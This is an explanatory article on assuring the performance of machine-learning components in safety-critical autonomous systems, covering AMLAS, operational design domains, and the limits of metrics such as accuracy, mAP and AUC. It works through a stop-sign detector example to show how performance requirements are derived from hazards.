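# Performance of Machine Learning Models as an Assurance Requirement in Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems

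## Why performance must be assured, and what the reporting problem is

Performance assurance for machine learning (ML) means showing, before an autonomous system goes into use, that its ML components perform well enough for the system to be safe. An ML component is a part that learned its behaviour from data. Engineers mostly use ML components for tasks that nobody can write down as a set of rules, such as recognising a road sign in a video image.

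*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a driverless car's stop-sign detector as its worked example. A camera feeds the detector a stream of frames. In each frame, the detector draws a rectangle around every object it finds, then labels it, for example as "car" or "stop sign". The results go into a database that tracks the objects around the car, and a decision component uses the database to control the brakes, accelerator and steering.

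Suppose the developers test the detector on images it was not trained on and report that it is 95% accurate. That number does little to help a safety engineer decide whether the car may drive. The camera films each sign over many frames, so a few missed frames per sign may do no harm. But if the same total number of misses were concentrated on a few signs behind overgrown branches, the car would drive through those junctions without stopping. The accuracy figure also doesn't measure how far away the detector can pick up a sign. A detector that works only at very close range leaves the car no room to brake, yet it could score well on close-up photographs.

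Errors also differ in their consequences. Besides the missed stop sign, Paterson and colleagues describe a sign that the detector recognises but puts in the wrong place. In their example, a car on a motorway could stop on the main carriageway because of a sign that applies only to vehicles leaving at the next exit. If the detector mistakes a tree or an advertising board for a stop sign, the car may brake for nothing and the driver behind may run into it. A plain accuracy figure counts a missed sign and an imaginary one equally, and may not count the misplaced one at all.

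Engineers can check conventional software against a detailed specification. An ML component has no such specification, because its developers supply examples instead. In supervised learning, the most common method for such detectors, they collect pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct label. They assume that some unknown function f produced the labels, so that y = f(x), and they search for a function h that approximates f. Since nobody can write f down, tests of h on new data must provide much of the assurance that checking against a specification would otherwise provide.

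Those tests can cover only a tiny part of what the detector may meet, since a single high-definition frame contains over six million values. *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards* (Neogi, 2024), a NASA presentation to the US aviation regulator, contrasts ML components with physical parts. Physical behaviour is continuous, so a few sample points support broad conclusions about a piece of metal, but limited testing of an ML component gives no compelling evidence about its behaviour under all conditions.

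### Assurance cases and the conditions in which they hold

Regulators in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require developers to explain in writing why a system is safe. Engineers call this document a safety case. It is a type of assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system holds in a stated context.

For the stop-sign detector, the top claim might be that, in the defined environment, it satisfies the safety requirements engineers have allocated to it. The context specifies the car, its camera and brakes, and the roads it drives on. An assumption is something the case relies on without proving, here that the earlier hazard analysis found the right requirements. The argument splits the top claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence, such as a test result or a development log, to support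 it directly.

Paterson and colleagues stress that an assurance argument holds only as long as its context does. A new camera or a move to another country can invalidate an assurance case even if the model hasn't changed. Neogi therefore argues that engineers must check the component, check the assumptions about its surroundings, and then check that the two together have the intended effect. A test score contributes only to the check on the component.

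For a road vehicle, much of the context is defined by the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions in which the makers intend the driving system to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, mentions limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. For example, a car's ODD might cover a single city's streets in daylight, without snow, up to a certain speed. An international standard, *Road Vehicles*, sets requirements for the taxonomy and format developers use to define an ODD.

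Under guidance from the University of York, developers must demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within its operating conditions and detects when they no longer hold. They must also show that it can then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. Developers who cannot show enough safety within the operating conditions may have to narrow them.

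Whether test data are relevant depends on the system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is meant to operate. A data set containing only German road signs would not be relevant to a system for British roads, however well the system scored on it. How to make sure that an ODD is complete is still being researched, so there can be doubt about the ODD as well as about the test results.

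### AMLAS in outline

The best-known method for building a safety case around an ML component is Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which comes from the same university. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published the first version in February 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The method has six stages that run alongside ordinary development.

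Engineers first describe the system, its environment and the component's role, and allocate safety requirements to the component. They then translate these into requirements suited to a learned model, covering at least its performance and robustness. Next, they specify and gather the data, train and select a model, and verify it on data kept separate from development. Finally, they put the model into the real system, test the integration and plan how to monitor it in use. Each stage produces part of the safety case, and the team returns to an earlier stage if the results are poor. For example, if verification shows that the detector performs poorly in fog, they may revise the robustness requirements and collect more foggy images.

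Researchers have applied the method to a decision aid for treating sepsis, a pedestrian emergency braking system and a wildfire alert system. These applications show that people can complete the method, but not whether systems built with it have fewer accidents.

### Four properties of a learned model

AMLAS started from a survey of the field, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021; preprint 2019), which reviewed methods for producing evidence about ML components for use in assurance cases. The survey divides a component's lifecycle into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment, and lists the properties that the output of each stage should have. A learned model should be performant, robust, reusable and interpretable, though the relative importance of these properties depends on the operating context.

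A model is reusable if developers can use it, or parts of it, in a system for which it was not originally intended. For example, a network trained to recognise faces for authentication may contain features that also help to detect a tired operator. An interpretable model can produce material that helps people analyse its output. A decision tree, for instance, can support a written explanation of why a vehicle handed control to its driver. Both properties affect safety, because a reused model can bring faults into the new system and an explanation may help an engineer find them.

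Ashmore and colleagues call a model performant if it does what its developers expect of it, judged by one or more measures that capture "relevant characteristics" of its output. A measure may be a traditional one, such as classification accuracy or mean squared error, but their survey also includes measures that take account of the system and environment around the model.

A model is robust if it still performs well when the inputs it receives in use differ from its training data. The difference may come from the environment, as with a flooded road, or from the system itself, as with a failed sensor. Ashmore and colleagues deliberately use the word in this wide sense, whereas many machine learning researchers use it more narrowly, for a model's ability to handle examples that were not in its training data.

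The stop-sign detector can be performant without being robust. If its developers trained it on clear, dry, daylight pictures and it meets every target on new pictures of the same sort, it is performant on those measures. But it is not robust if it then misses half the signs in fog, or after a stone cracks the camera lens. A poor detector may be robust to fog because it does hardly worse there than in sunshine, but it is still not performant.

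### The reporting problem

The definition of performant depends on the word "relevant", and Ashmore and colleagues think current practice falls short on this point. Developers like a single number because it is easy to produce and lets them rank candidate models and pick the "best" one. As a result, Ashmore and colleagues judge, people over-report simple metrics and do not state explicitly how these relate to the domain in which the system will operate. The survey does not count how often this happens, so the criticism rests on its authors' knowledge of the field. They also give a technical reason for concern, arguing that aggregated measures cannot evaluate a model effectively outside the simplest scenarios, and that the operating environment affects which trade-off between measures is right.

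Their list of open research challenges for model learning begins with this problem, as ML01, "Selecting measures which represent operational context". Their discussion describes the challenge slightly differently, as ensuring that reported measures convey enough contextually relevant information. A developer can succeed at selecting a measure but fail to convey the context, or the reverse. For example, a developer might choose a sensible measure, such as the share of stop signs missed within braking distance, but publish it without mentioning that every test drive took place at noon. Another might describe the test conditions in full but report plain accuracy, which lumps together errors with very different consequences.

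To solve ML01, a developer needs measures that reflect the operating context, which consists of the system that uses the model's output, its environment, the component's role and the hazards. The developer also needs to present the results so that a reader can tell what they mean in that context. This may be called contextual reporting. Ashmore and colleagues also ask that the assurance case include a clear justification for the choice of metrics.

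The survey lists ten challenges for model learning and traces five of them, including ML01, to the need to bring the operating context into the learning stage. Another of the five is how to infer from evaluation metrics whether a model is robust in a way that is meaningful in that context.

Ashmore and colleagues make a related demand in the survey's section on model verification, the stage at which people check the finished model against its requirements. They write that verification results should be "contextually relevant", meaning that people can map the test cases, and any properties that engineers prove mathematically, to meaningful aspects of the system that will use the model. For a model in an autonomous car, for example, robustness to changes in image contrast is less meaningful than robustness to changes in the weather.

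Testing a detector on images with reduced contrast does not replace testing it in fog, even though fog reduces contrast. A safety engineer can find out how often fog occurs on a route and can restrict the ODD to exclude it. Contrast is a property of pixels, and the engineer has no comparable way to find out how often it will drop by some percentage or to prohibit driving when it does. Fog also changes more in an image than its contrast, so a detector could pass the contrast test and fail in fog.

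Mathematical proofs of robustness have the same problem. A typical proof guarantees that the model's decision stays the same for every input within a small distance of a given image. This guarantee is strong, but it gives little indication of which real disturbances the system can tolerate, or how likely they are. Some test methods do better. DeepTest, a tool for autonomous driving, adds realistic synthetic fog or lens distortion to existing images and checks whether the model's answer changes. Overall, however, the survey found that verification methods mostly supported comprehensive coverage and supported contextual relevance poorly.

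ML01 concerns the measures developers use to describe a learned model, while contextual relevance concerns the tests and proofs others later use to check it. Solving one problem would not automatically solve the other. For example, a well-chosen measure computed on meaningless image distortions is still weak evidence of how the model will perform on a road.

### Why safety belongs to a system in its context

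Neogi argues that safety is "not an intrinsic property of an ML component", and that the same component may be safe in one system and unsafe in another. Better measures alone would therefore not let engineers certify the detector as safe. A shuttle moving slowly around a car park needs far less warning of a stop sign than a car on a fast rural road, so the same detector, with the same test scores, could be good enough for the shuttle and dangerous in the car.

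Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson make the same point in *2.3 Implementing requirements using ML*, which is guidance for practising engineers. They also think it is usually unreasonable to expect an ML model to be as reliable as a traditional component, so the wider system has to tolerate an occasional wrong output. Whether an error rate is acceptable therefore depends partly on how the rest of the system handles the errors.

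A system can also fail after its detector has worked correctly. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, recalled software in May 2026 because of how its cars responded to flooded roads. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, a car on a higher-speed road might slow but not stop after detecting a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross, so the software could have passed a test of flood detection alone.

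Waymo's school bus incidents are less clear-cut, but they involve more of the system beyond the model. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm and then moved off too early. Waymo had already updated the software when another incident occurred in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026, in daylight and clear weather. According to a preliminary account by US accident investigators, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past without a collision while the stop arms were still out.

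The investigators have not yet determined a cause, but the car's query suggests that its perception system had not settled the matter. But the car remained stopped until a person answered that query incorrectly, and tests of an object detector do not cover that person's answers. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the software update had been adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reported that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete.

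A model's output can be hazardous even when it counts as correct. Paterson and colleagues report on an AI system that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer, for which a team had used AMLAS. Once the system was in use, people noticed a hazard that the design-stage analysis had missed: "True positive classification but under-annotated tissue map". The system had correctly classified the case as positive but had marked too little of the tissue, an error that a count of correct classifications would not show.

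Paterson and colleagues (2025) distinguish assuring the safety of ML components, which is the purpose of AMLAS, from making claims about their reliability or performance. A performance claim can be true of a model and a data set, but a safety claim makes sense only with respect to the system, the component's role in it, the environment and the hazards present. In the first stage of AMLAS, engineers therefore state what the component must do without mentioning any machine learning technology or metric. They introduce metrics in the second stage, where they must justify that a threshold on a metric represents safe operation, and one number is rarely enough for that.

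AMLAS still requires performance figures as evidence, but the distinction changes the order of work. A developer who starts with a good score and then looks for a safety claim to match has no assurance that the score measures anything hazardous. Paterson and colleagues also concede that AMLAS covers only the component, and that developers must combine it with guidance on the safety of the whole system.

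The 2025 paper does not claim to have solved ML01 either. It lists how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements among the key open questions. Civil aviation has the same gap. Aircraft safety assessments produce numerical safety objectives, but in conventional systems engineers have broken these down and verified them only for hardware. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) expects regulators to require the same for machine-learnt components. It notes that it is still unclear how to select the safety-related metrics or which values to accept, and offers what it calls an initial method for deriving them.

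## What standard performance measures show and hide

Most performance figures for a classifier are calculated from the confusion matrix, a small table of counts. Suppose a simplified detector decides only whether each camera frame contains a pedestrian. Frames with a pedestrian are positives, and the rest are negatives. The developers run the detector on 1,000 frames, 100 of them positive, and compare its answers with human labels. The counts below come from a worked example in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial whose figures readers can recompute.

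| | Detector reports a pedestrian | Detector reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present (100 frames) | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN), or misses |
| No pedestrian (900 frames) | 90 false positives (FP), or false alarms | 810 true negatives (TN) |

The usual measures are ratios of these four counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all frames the detector got right: (TP + TN) / all = 890/1,000 = 0.89.
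- Recall, also called sensitivity or the true positive rate, is the share of pedestrian frames it found: TP / (TP + FN) = 80/100 = 0.80.
- Precision is the share of its alarms that were correct: TP / (TP + FP) = 80/170 = 0.47.
- Specificity is the share of empty frames it left alone: TN / (TN + FP) = 810/900 = 0.90.
- The false positive rate is the share of empty frames in which it raised an alarm: FP / (TN + FP) = 90/900 = 0.10, or one minus specificity.

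This detector's accuracy of 0.89 does not show that it misses a fifth of the frames with pedestrians or that more than half of its alarms are false.

Accuracy is a weighted average of recall and specificity: accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × specificity, where π is the prevalence, or the share of frames that are positive. When pedestrians are rare, nearly all the weight falls on specificity. If 1% of frames contain a pedestrian, a detector that never reports one has 99% accuracy and zero recall. Baygin and colleagues compared a rule that always predicts negative with a model that found 80 of 100 positives among 10,000 cases. The rule had higher accuracy than the model (0.990 against 0.949) but lower balanced accuracy, the unweighted average of recall and specificity (0.500 against 0.875).

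Many developers report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). It leaves out true negatives, so a detector can't get a high F1 by detecting nothing. But F1 counts every miss equally. In an example scenario from *EPSM* (2025), F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93 while the system failed to detect a vehicle on a collision course.

### Rare events and false alarms

Precision depends on how common pedestrians are in the test set as well as on the detector. With recall R and false positive rate F,

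precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

A much better detector might have a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.01. If half the test frames contain a pedestrian, its precision is about 0.99. If one frame in a thousand does, the same detector's precision is about 0.09. Among 100,000 frames at that rate, 100 contain a pedestrian and the detector finds 95 of them, but it also raises 999 false alarms in the other 99,900.

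A test set with a high share of pedestrians is sensible for measuring recall, because it contains enough of them for a reliable estimate, but it makes precision look higher than it would be in deployment, where pedestrians are rarer. In *Cost Curves*, Drummond and Holte (2005) distinguish the share of positives in the training data, in the test data and in deployment, and argue that estimates of performance should use the deployment share. They cite a public DNA data set in which half the examples are positive, whereas in real sequences the ratio is closer to one in twenty.

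Readers can work out precision for their own roads if a developer reports recall and the false positive rate, but not if it reports precision alone. The calculation is accurate only if both rates stay the same from one place to another, and darkness or crowding may change them.

A low false positive rate can also be hard to interpret without knowing how often the detector runs. At 30 frames a second on an empty road, a rate of 0.01 per frame means 18 false alarms a minute on average. How often the car brakes in response depends on how its tracking software handles an object that appears in only one frame.

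### Boxes, overlap and mean average precision

A real object detector must also locate the pedestrian. It draws a box, which developers compare with the box a human annotator drew. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and the detector's box is 20 pixels to the right of the annotator's, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67.

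Developers then choose an IoU threshold, typically 0.5, above which a box counts as correct. A box of the right size can be a third of its width off to one side before its IoU falls to 0.5. That error may be harmless or serious, depending on where the pedestrian stands and where the car is going. Paterson and colleagues note that IoU is not a distance in metres. According to *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026), measures of this type rank average localisation well but treat many kinds of error alike.

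Specificity makes little sense for boxes because an image contains countless places where the detector rightly drew nothing. Developers therefore use average precision (AP), which needs only precision and recall. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes the standard procedure. The detector gives every box a confidence score. The developers rank the boxes by score, from highest to lowest, mark each as correct or incorrect, and recalculate precision and recall as they go down the list.

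Suppose the test images contain four pedestrians and the detector returns five boxes:

| Rank by confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Recall rises by 0.25 at ranks 1, 2 and 4, so AP = 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean AP across all classes, such as pedestrians, cars and signs. mAP@50 is mAP at an intersection-over-union (IoU) threshold of 0.5. mAP@50:95 is the average of mAP at ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so tighter boxes score higher.

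The detector in the example never found the fourth pedestrian, and AP is 0.69 whether that person was far away on the pavement or directly in front of the car. AP also combines results from different confidence thresholds, although a car has to act on boxes above one fixed threshold. If the car accepts only the top two boxes, precision is 1.00 and recall is 0.50, and if it accepts all five, precision is 0.60 and recall is 0.75.

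False boxes at the bottom of the ranking do not lower AP. If the detector returned another twenty false boxes, all less confident than the five in the table, AP would still be 0.69, but a car with a low confidence threshold would have to deal with all of them. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists this insensitivity among the weaknesses of AP, along with differences in how common software libraries calculate it.

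Even the ranking of two detectors can depend on such details. In a 2022 competition to find dividing cells in microscope images, entrants' programs discarded detections below a confidence cut-off before scoring, so their precision-recall curves stopped early. Average precision (AP) usually treats the missing part of a curve as zero precision, which penalises programs whose curves stop sooner. *Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species* (2023), the organisers' report, says that one method looked better than the winner on AP because it used a lower cut-off, although the curves clearly favoured the winner.

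AP also requires confidence scores to rank detections, and some newer models don't supply them. *WasteBench* (2026), a test of litter and waste detection, included vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. These models returned boxes without scores, so the paper reports precision, recall and F1 for them instead.

### ROC curves and cost curves

The simplified detector, which only classifies whether a frame contains a pedestrian, has a confidence threshold too. With a lower threshold, it detects more of the frames that contain pedestrians but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. A perfect detector's curve passes through the top left corner, where recall is 1 and the false positive rate is 0.

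The area under the curve (AUC) reduces the plot to one number, the probability that a randomly chosen positive frame scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

AUC does not change with prevalence, which helps developers compare detectors across data sets but hides the burden of false alarms when positives are rare. Baygin and colleagues took 100 positive and 100 negative scores, then repeated each negative 99 times, so that positives fell from half the cases to 1%. AUC was 0.866 both times, while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. For this reason, *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), another tutorial, recommends that a report meant for deployment also include the confusion counts at the threshold people will use.

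AUC also doesn't measure whether the scores work as probabilities. If a pedestrian detector is well calibrated, about 90% of the frames it scores at 0.9 contain pedestrians. Baygin and colleagues stretched and compressed one set of scores without changing their order. All three versions had an AUC of 0.825 and an accuracy of 0.769, but one was overconfident and another underconfident. A decision component that treats the score as a probability would act differently on each version.

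To choose between detectors, engineers also need to know how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose 1% of frames contain a pedestrian. Detector A has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.02. Detector B has a recall of 0.98 and a false positive rate of 0.06. In 10,000 frames, A misses 10 pedestrian frames and raises 198 false alarms, while B misses 2 and raises 594.

Suppose a false alarm has a weight of 1 and a miss has a weight of k. The weighted total of errors is 10k + 198 for A and 2k + 594 for B. The two totals are equal when k = 49.5.

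| Share of frames with a pedestrian | Cost of a miss | Total cost, A | Total cost, B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 398 | 634 | A |
| 1% | 100 | 1,198 | 794 | B |
| 5% | 20 | 1,190 | 770 | B |

The ranking of the two detectors reverses when k, the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm, rises from 20 to 100. It also reverses if k stays at 20 but pedestrians become five times as common. A has the higher accuracy at 1% prevalence, 97.9% to 94.0%, because accuracy weights misses and false alarms equally (k = 1).

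Drummond and Holte developed cost curves to make such crossings visible. In the simplest version, which treats both errors as equally bad, the graph shows the error rate at every possible prevalence. Each detector at a fixed threshold is a straight line that runs from its false positive rate on the left, where every frame is negative, to its miss rate on the right, where every frame is positive. If one error is worse than the other, the horizontal axis combines prevalence with the relative severity of the errors, and the lines keep their shape. A's line rises from 0.02 to 0.10 and B's falls from 0.06 to 0.02, so they cross a third of the way along the axis. An engineer who knows only roughly how common pedestrians are, and how bad a miss is, can see whether the plausible range lies entirely on one side of the crossing.

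AUC doesn't measure how well a model performs at the cost ratio that applies in use. Drummond and Holte quote the statisticians Adams and Hand, who called an average over all cost ratios "worthless" when two ROC curves cross and the real ratio is known to lie on one side of the crossing. Hand later showed that AUC also contains a hidden assumption about cost ratios. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) restates this result. For calibrated scores, AUC averages the cost of errors over many cost ratios, and the distribution of the model's own scores determines how much each ratio counts. In effect, how heavily AUC penalises a missed pedestrian depends on the model being evaluated.

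The choice of threshold has similar consequences. Baygin and colleagues tested five rules for setting one model's threshold, assigning a miss 20 times the cost of a false alarm. The threshold with the best F1 had the highest cost of the five, at 473.5 per 1,000 cases. A rule that required a recall of at least 0.95 had a cost of 274.0, slightly less than the 279.5 for the rule that chose the threshold with the lowest cost on earlier data.

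### Training losses and early trade-offs

A training algorithm adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss. Ashmore and colleagues warn that the loss may contain simplifying assumptions that make optimisation easier, and that these "must not be present when assessing model performance".

The number of missed pedestrians would make a poor loss. It changes only in whole units, so a small adjustment to the model usually leaves it the same and gives the algorithm no direction in which to improve. Developers use a smooth substitute, often the log loss. For a frame with a pedestrian, the log loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to a pedestrian being there.

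A model's training loss can improve while its detection of pedestrians gets worse. Suppose a car reacts when the estimated probability of a pedestrian is at least 0.5, and two frames each contain a pedestrian. One model gives probabilities of 0.55 and 0.60, for a total cross-entropy loss of 1.11, and detects both pedestrians. Another gives 0.45 and 0.90 and misses one, but its total loss is only 0.90, so training to minimize loss would favor it.

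Developers may also add a complexity penalty to the loss, or include pedestrians in the training data far more often than they appear on the road. These changes can help the model learn, but they should not be part of a claim about how often the finished detector misses a pedestrian.

Formulas used to train a model can also measure its performance once it is finished. Flores and colleagues argue that people underuse log loss and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, for this purpose. They show that the Brier score equals the average cost of errors over all cost ratios between false alarms and misses, provided the user always picks the best threshold for each ratio. Some of those ratios make a false alarm far worse than a missed pedestrian, so they also derive versions restricted to a plausible range. The developer has to justify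 the assumption behind the formula, whether or not the formula was also used in training.

When no single model balances misses and false alarms acceptably, developers can combine several models from the ROC curve into a better one. Ashmore and colleagues object that developers must then choose the balance during training, which isn't feasible if the environment keeps changing or there are many objectives. Their survey lists postponing the choice until the system is running as open challenge ML02, "Multi-objective performance evaluation at run-time".

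In the example above, where a miss is given a weight of 20, detector A is better on a road where 1% of frames contain a pedestrian, and B is better where 5% do. A car may drive on both kinds of road within ten minutes. The weight of a miss also changes, since hitting someone at 50 km/h does more harm than at 10 km/h.

No popular score supplies a threshold that suits all conditions. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025), which deals with credit risk, found that the best thresholds for F1 and for balanced accuracy both rose as positives became rarer. The best thresholds for F1 also varied widely between repeated samples with the same proportion of positives.

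Changing a threshold while the car is driving is technically easy. It is harder for the car to estimate how common pedestrians are at that moment and how bad each error would be, and for its makers to have evidence that every setting it might choose is safe. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) addresses part of this problem by making the prevalence in deployment and the relative severity of errors explicit inputs to the evaluation, and by allowing for uncertainty about the environment. Developers can use this evaluation before release to find a model that performs well across a range of conditions, but it doesn't choose the threshold at run time.

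### When one score is enough

Single scores help a team rank its candidate models and give researchers a common scale for comparing methods. If the team also sets a pass mark before testing, no one can pick the most flattering measure afterwards.

A single score is enough to compare two detectors when one has both higher recall and a lower false positive rate on the same data, because accuracy, F1 and expected cost will all rank that detector higher. It is also enough when engineers know the prevalence and the cost ratio, because they can then use expected cost, which accounts for both.

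Comparisons are usually more trustworthy than the scores themselves, though recent evidence makes this less certain. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four widely used image collections more thoroughly. In KITTI, a collection of street scenes, the number of labelled objects rose by 60%, partly because the new annotators included areas the original ones had marked to be ignored. One detector, YOLOv8-L, was unchanged, but its AP fell from 74.7% to 26.7%.

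Penquitt and colleagues conclude that model rankings remained largely stable. Their results on two collections of everyday photographs support this, since only neighbouring models swapped places. On KITTI, however, the general-purpose detector Grounding DINO rose from fourth of six to first, because the models fine-tuned for the original data saw their scores fall so much. Rankings are therefore more reliable between models with similar training than between very different ones, and an AP value means little as an absolute measure without a description of the labels.

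A pass mark is hard to defend because detectors with the same score can differ in how safe they are. Paterson and colleagues doubt single numbers, but their stop-sign example requires a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. They chose mAP because it combines recall, precision and location. But a detector that makes no false reports and never finds a tenth of the signs has an average precision of 0.90, and so does one that finds every sign at a steady precision of 0.90. Only the first would cause a vehicle to miss stop signs and drive through junctions. Paterson and colleagues therefore also require developers to show that the chosen limit satisfies each of the separate safety requirements behind it, so the pass mark summarises an argument that developers have to make anyway.

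Other researchers have proposed systematic ways to choose a measure. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a framework from biomedical imaging, recommends measures based on a "problem fingerprint" in which users describe their task. Flores and colleagues base the choice on whether the user can decide each case independently or has a fixed quota of positive decisions, and on whether the threshold is known in advance. A hospital with ten free intensive care beds has a quota, so measures of ranking such as AUC make sense there. For a car, which has no quota of emergency stops, Flores and colleagues recommend net benefit if the threshold is known and the Brier score or log loss if it is uncertain. Net benefit credits correct detections and subtracts false alarms weighted by their relative harm.

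Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure for binary classifiers at two of the conferences, appearing in more than half the papers. AUC was the most common at the third, which specialises in health. These were research papers rather than safety cases, but the count supports an earlier complaint about simple metrics, which Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson made without figures. Even with better guidance on formulas, a car's developers would still need a cost ratio and a pass mark, which they have to work out from the hazards.

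## From a system hazard to a performance requirement

Engineers have to derive a detector's required performance from a limit on accidents. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found that existing safety cases for automated driving leave out the steps of this derivation. For example, one template they cite includes sample claims that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that an object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them, but it does not connect the detection rate to the crash rate.

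Paterson and colleagues describe the missing steps for their stop-sign detector. They give the final numerical requirements but not the calculations behind them, so the intermediate figures below are invented to show how the steps fit together.

### From missed signs to frames

The hazard is that the car fails to detect a stop sign, enters the junction and hits another vehicle. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, for example by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then estimate how many stop signs the car will meet in that distance. If they tolerate one missed sign in 100,000 miles, and the car meets 500 signs per 1,000 miles, it may miss one sign in 50,000, a probability of 2×10⁻⁵ per sign.

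The estimate of how many signs the car will meet strongly affects the calculated number of failures per hour. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, gives the example of a pedestrian detector that fails once in 1,000 attempts. The detector fails 0.06 times an hour in a city, where the assumed rate is one obstacle a minute, and 0.001 times an hour in the countryside, where the assumed rate is one obstacle an hour.

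Next, the engineers convert the probability per sign into a requirement on frames. The number of chances to detect a sign depends on the frame rate, and the number of detections needed depends on the decision component's rules. The detections must also come early enough for the car to stop comfortably, so the engineers have to make assumptions about its top speed and its braking on a bad road surface.

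The table shows what an 80-metre detection range provides at ten frames a second, assuming the car brakes at 3 m/s² and processing adds no delay.

| Speed | Braking distance | Distance left for detection | Frames before braking must start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 37.5 m | 42.5 m | 28 |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 66.7 m | 13.3 m | 6 |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 104.2 m | none | 0 |

Paterson and colleagues arrive at three safety requirements for the component:

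- SR1: It detects any stop sign on the car's planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: In each frame, the probability that it reports a stop sign on the planned route where there is none is below 1%.
- SR3: It places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

They do not state the speed, frame rate or tolerable number of misses behind these values, so a reader can't check whether 95% is strict enough. That depends heavily on how the missed frames are distributed.

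### How the misses are distributed

At 20 m/s the car has six frames to find the sign. If each frame is missed with a probability of 0.05, independently of the others, the chance of missing all six is 0.05⁶, or about 1.6×10⁻⁸. This is more than a thousand times lower than the tolerable probability of 2×10⁻⁵ in the example. But a decision component may wait for several detections before it acts. If it needs three out of the six, the chance of getting too few is 8.6×10⁻⁵, about four times the tolerable probability.

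Consecutive frames are not independent, however, because they show the same sign in the same light, behind the same branches, a tenth of a second apart. A detector that fails on one frame will often fail on the next. In the extreme case, it detects nineteen out of twenty signs in every frame where they appear and never detects the twentieth. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, this detector also scores 95%. But the car would miss 25 stop signs every 1,000 miles, when the engineers meant to allow one miss every 100,000 miles.

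"Any stop sign" in SR1 could also have a stricter meaning, that the detector must detect each individual sign in 95% of that sign's frames. The detector in the extreme case would fail this requirement. Results pooled across all signs do not show whether a detector meets it, so developers would have to group the frames by sign and report how many signs fell below 95%.

Misses can also cluster at long range, where a sign takes up only a few pixels. For a car travelling at a steady 20 m/s, six frames, or one sixth of those within 80 metres, come before the point where comfortable braking must start. A detector that misses 30% of those early frames and none of the later ones still detects the sign in 95% of the frames. Even if its misses are independent, it misses all six early frames for about one sign in 1,400. The car would then have to brake harder, or would overshoot the line.

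Salay and colleagues deal with clustering by making the dangerous pattern of errors part of the requirement. For each hazard, they define a driving scenario, such as a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. They use analysis and experiments to find the sequences of errors that would make the car turn when it shouldn't. One pattern covers every drive in which the detector misses a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30% of the frames. They break down the tolerable probability of a crash into how often the scenario arises, how often the pattern occurs and how often a crash follows.

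For the stop sign, such a requirement might limit the share of signs for which the detector gives fewer than three detections before the braking point. Clustered misses would raise that share immediately. However, the pattern depends on the car's decision rules and brakes, so changing either may require a new analysis. The argument also assumes that all other components work as designed, although engineers can adjust it for a known failure rate in a component such as the camera.

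### False detections and misplaced signs

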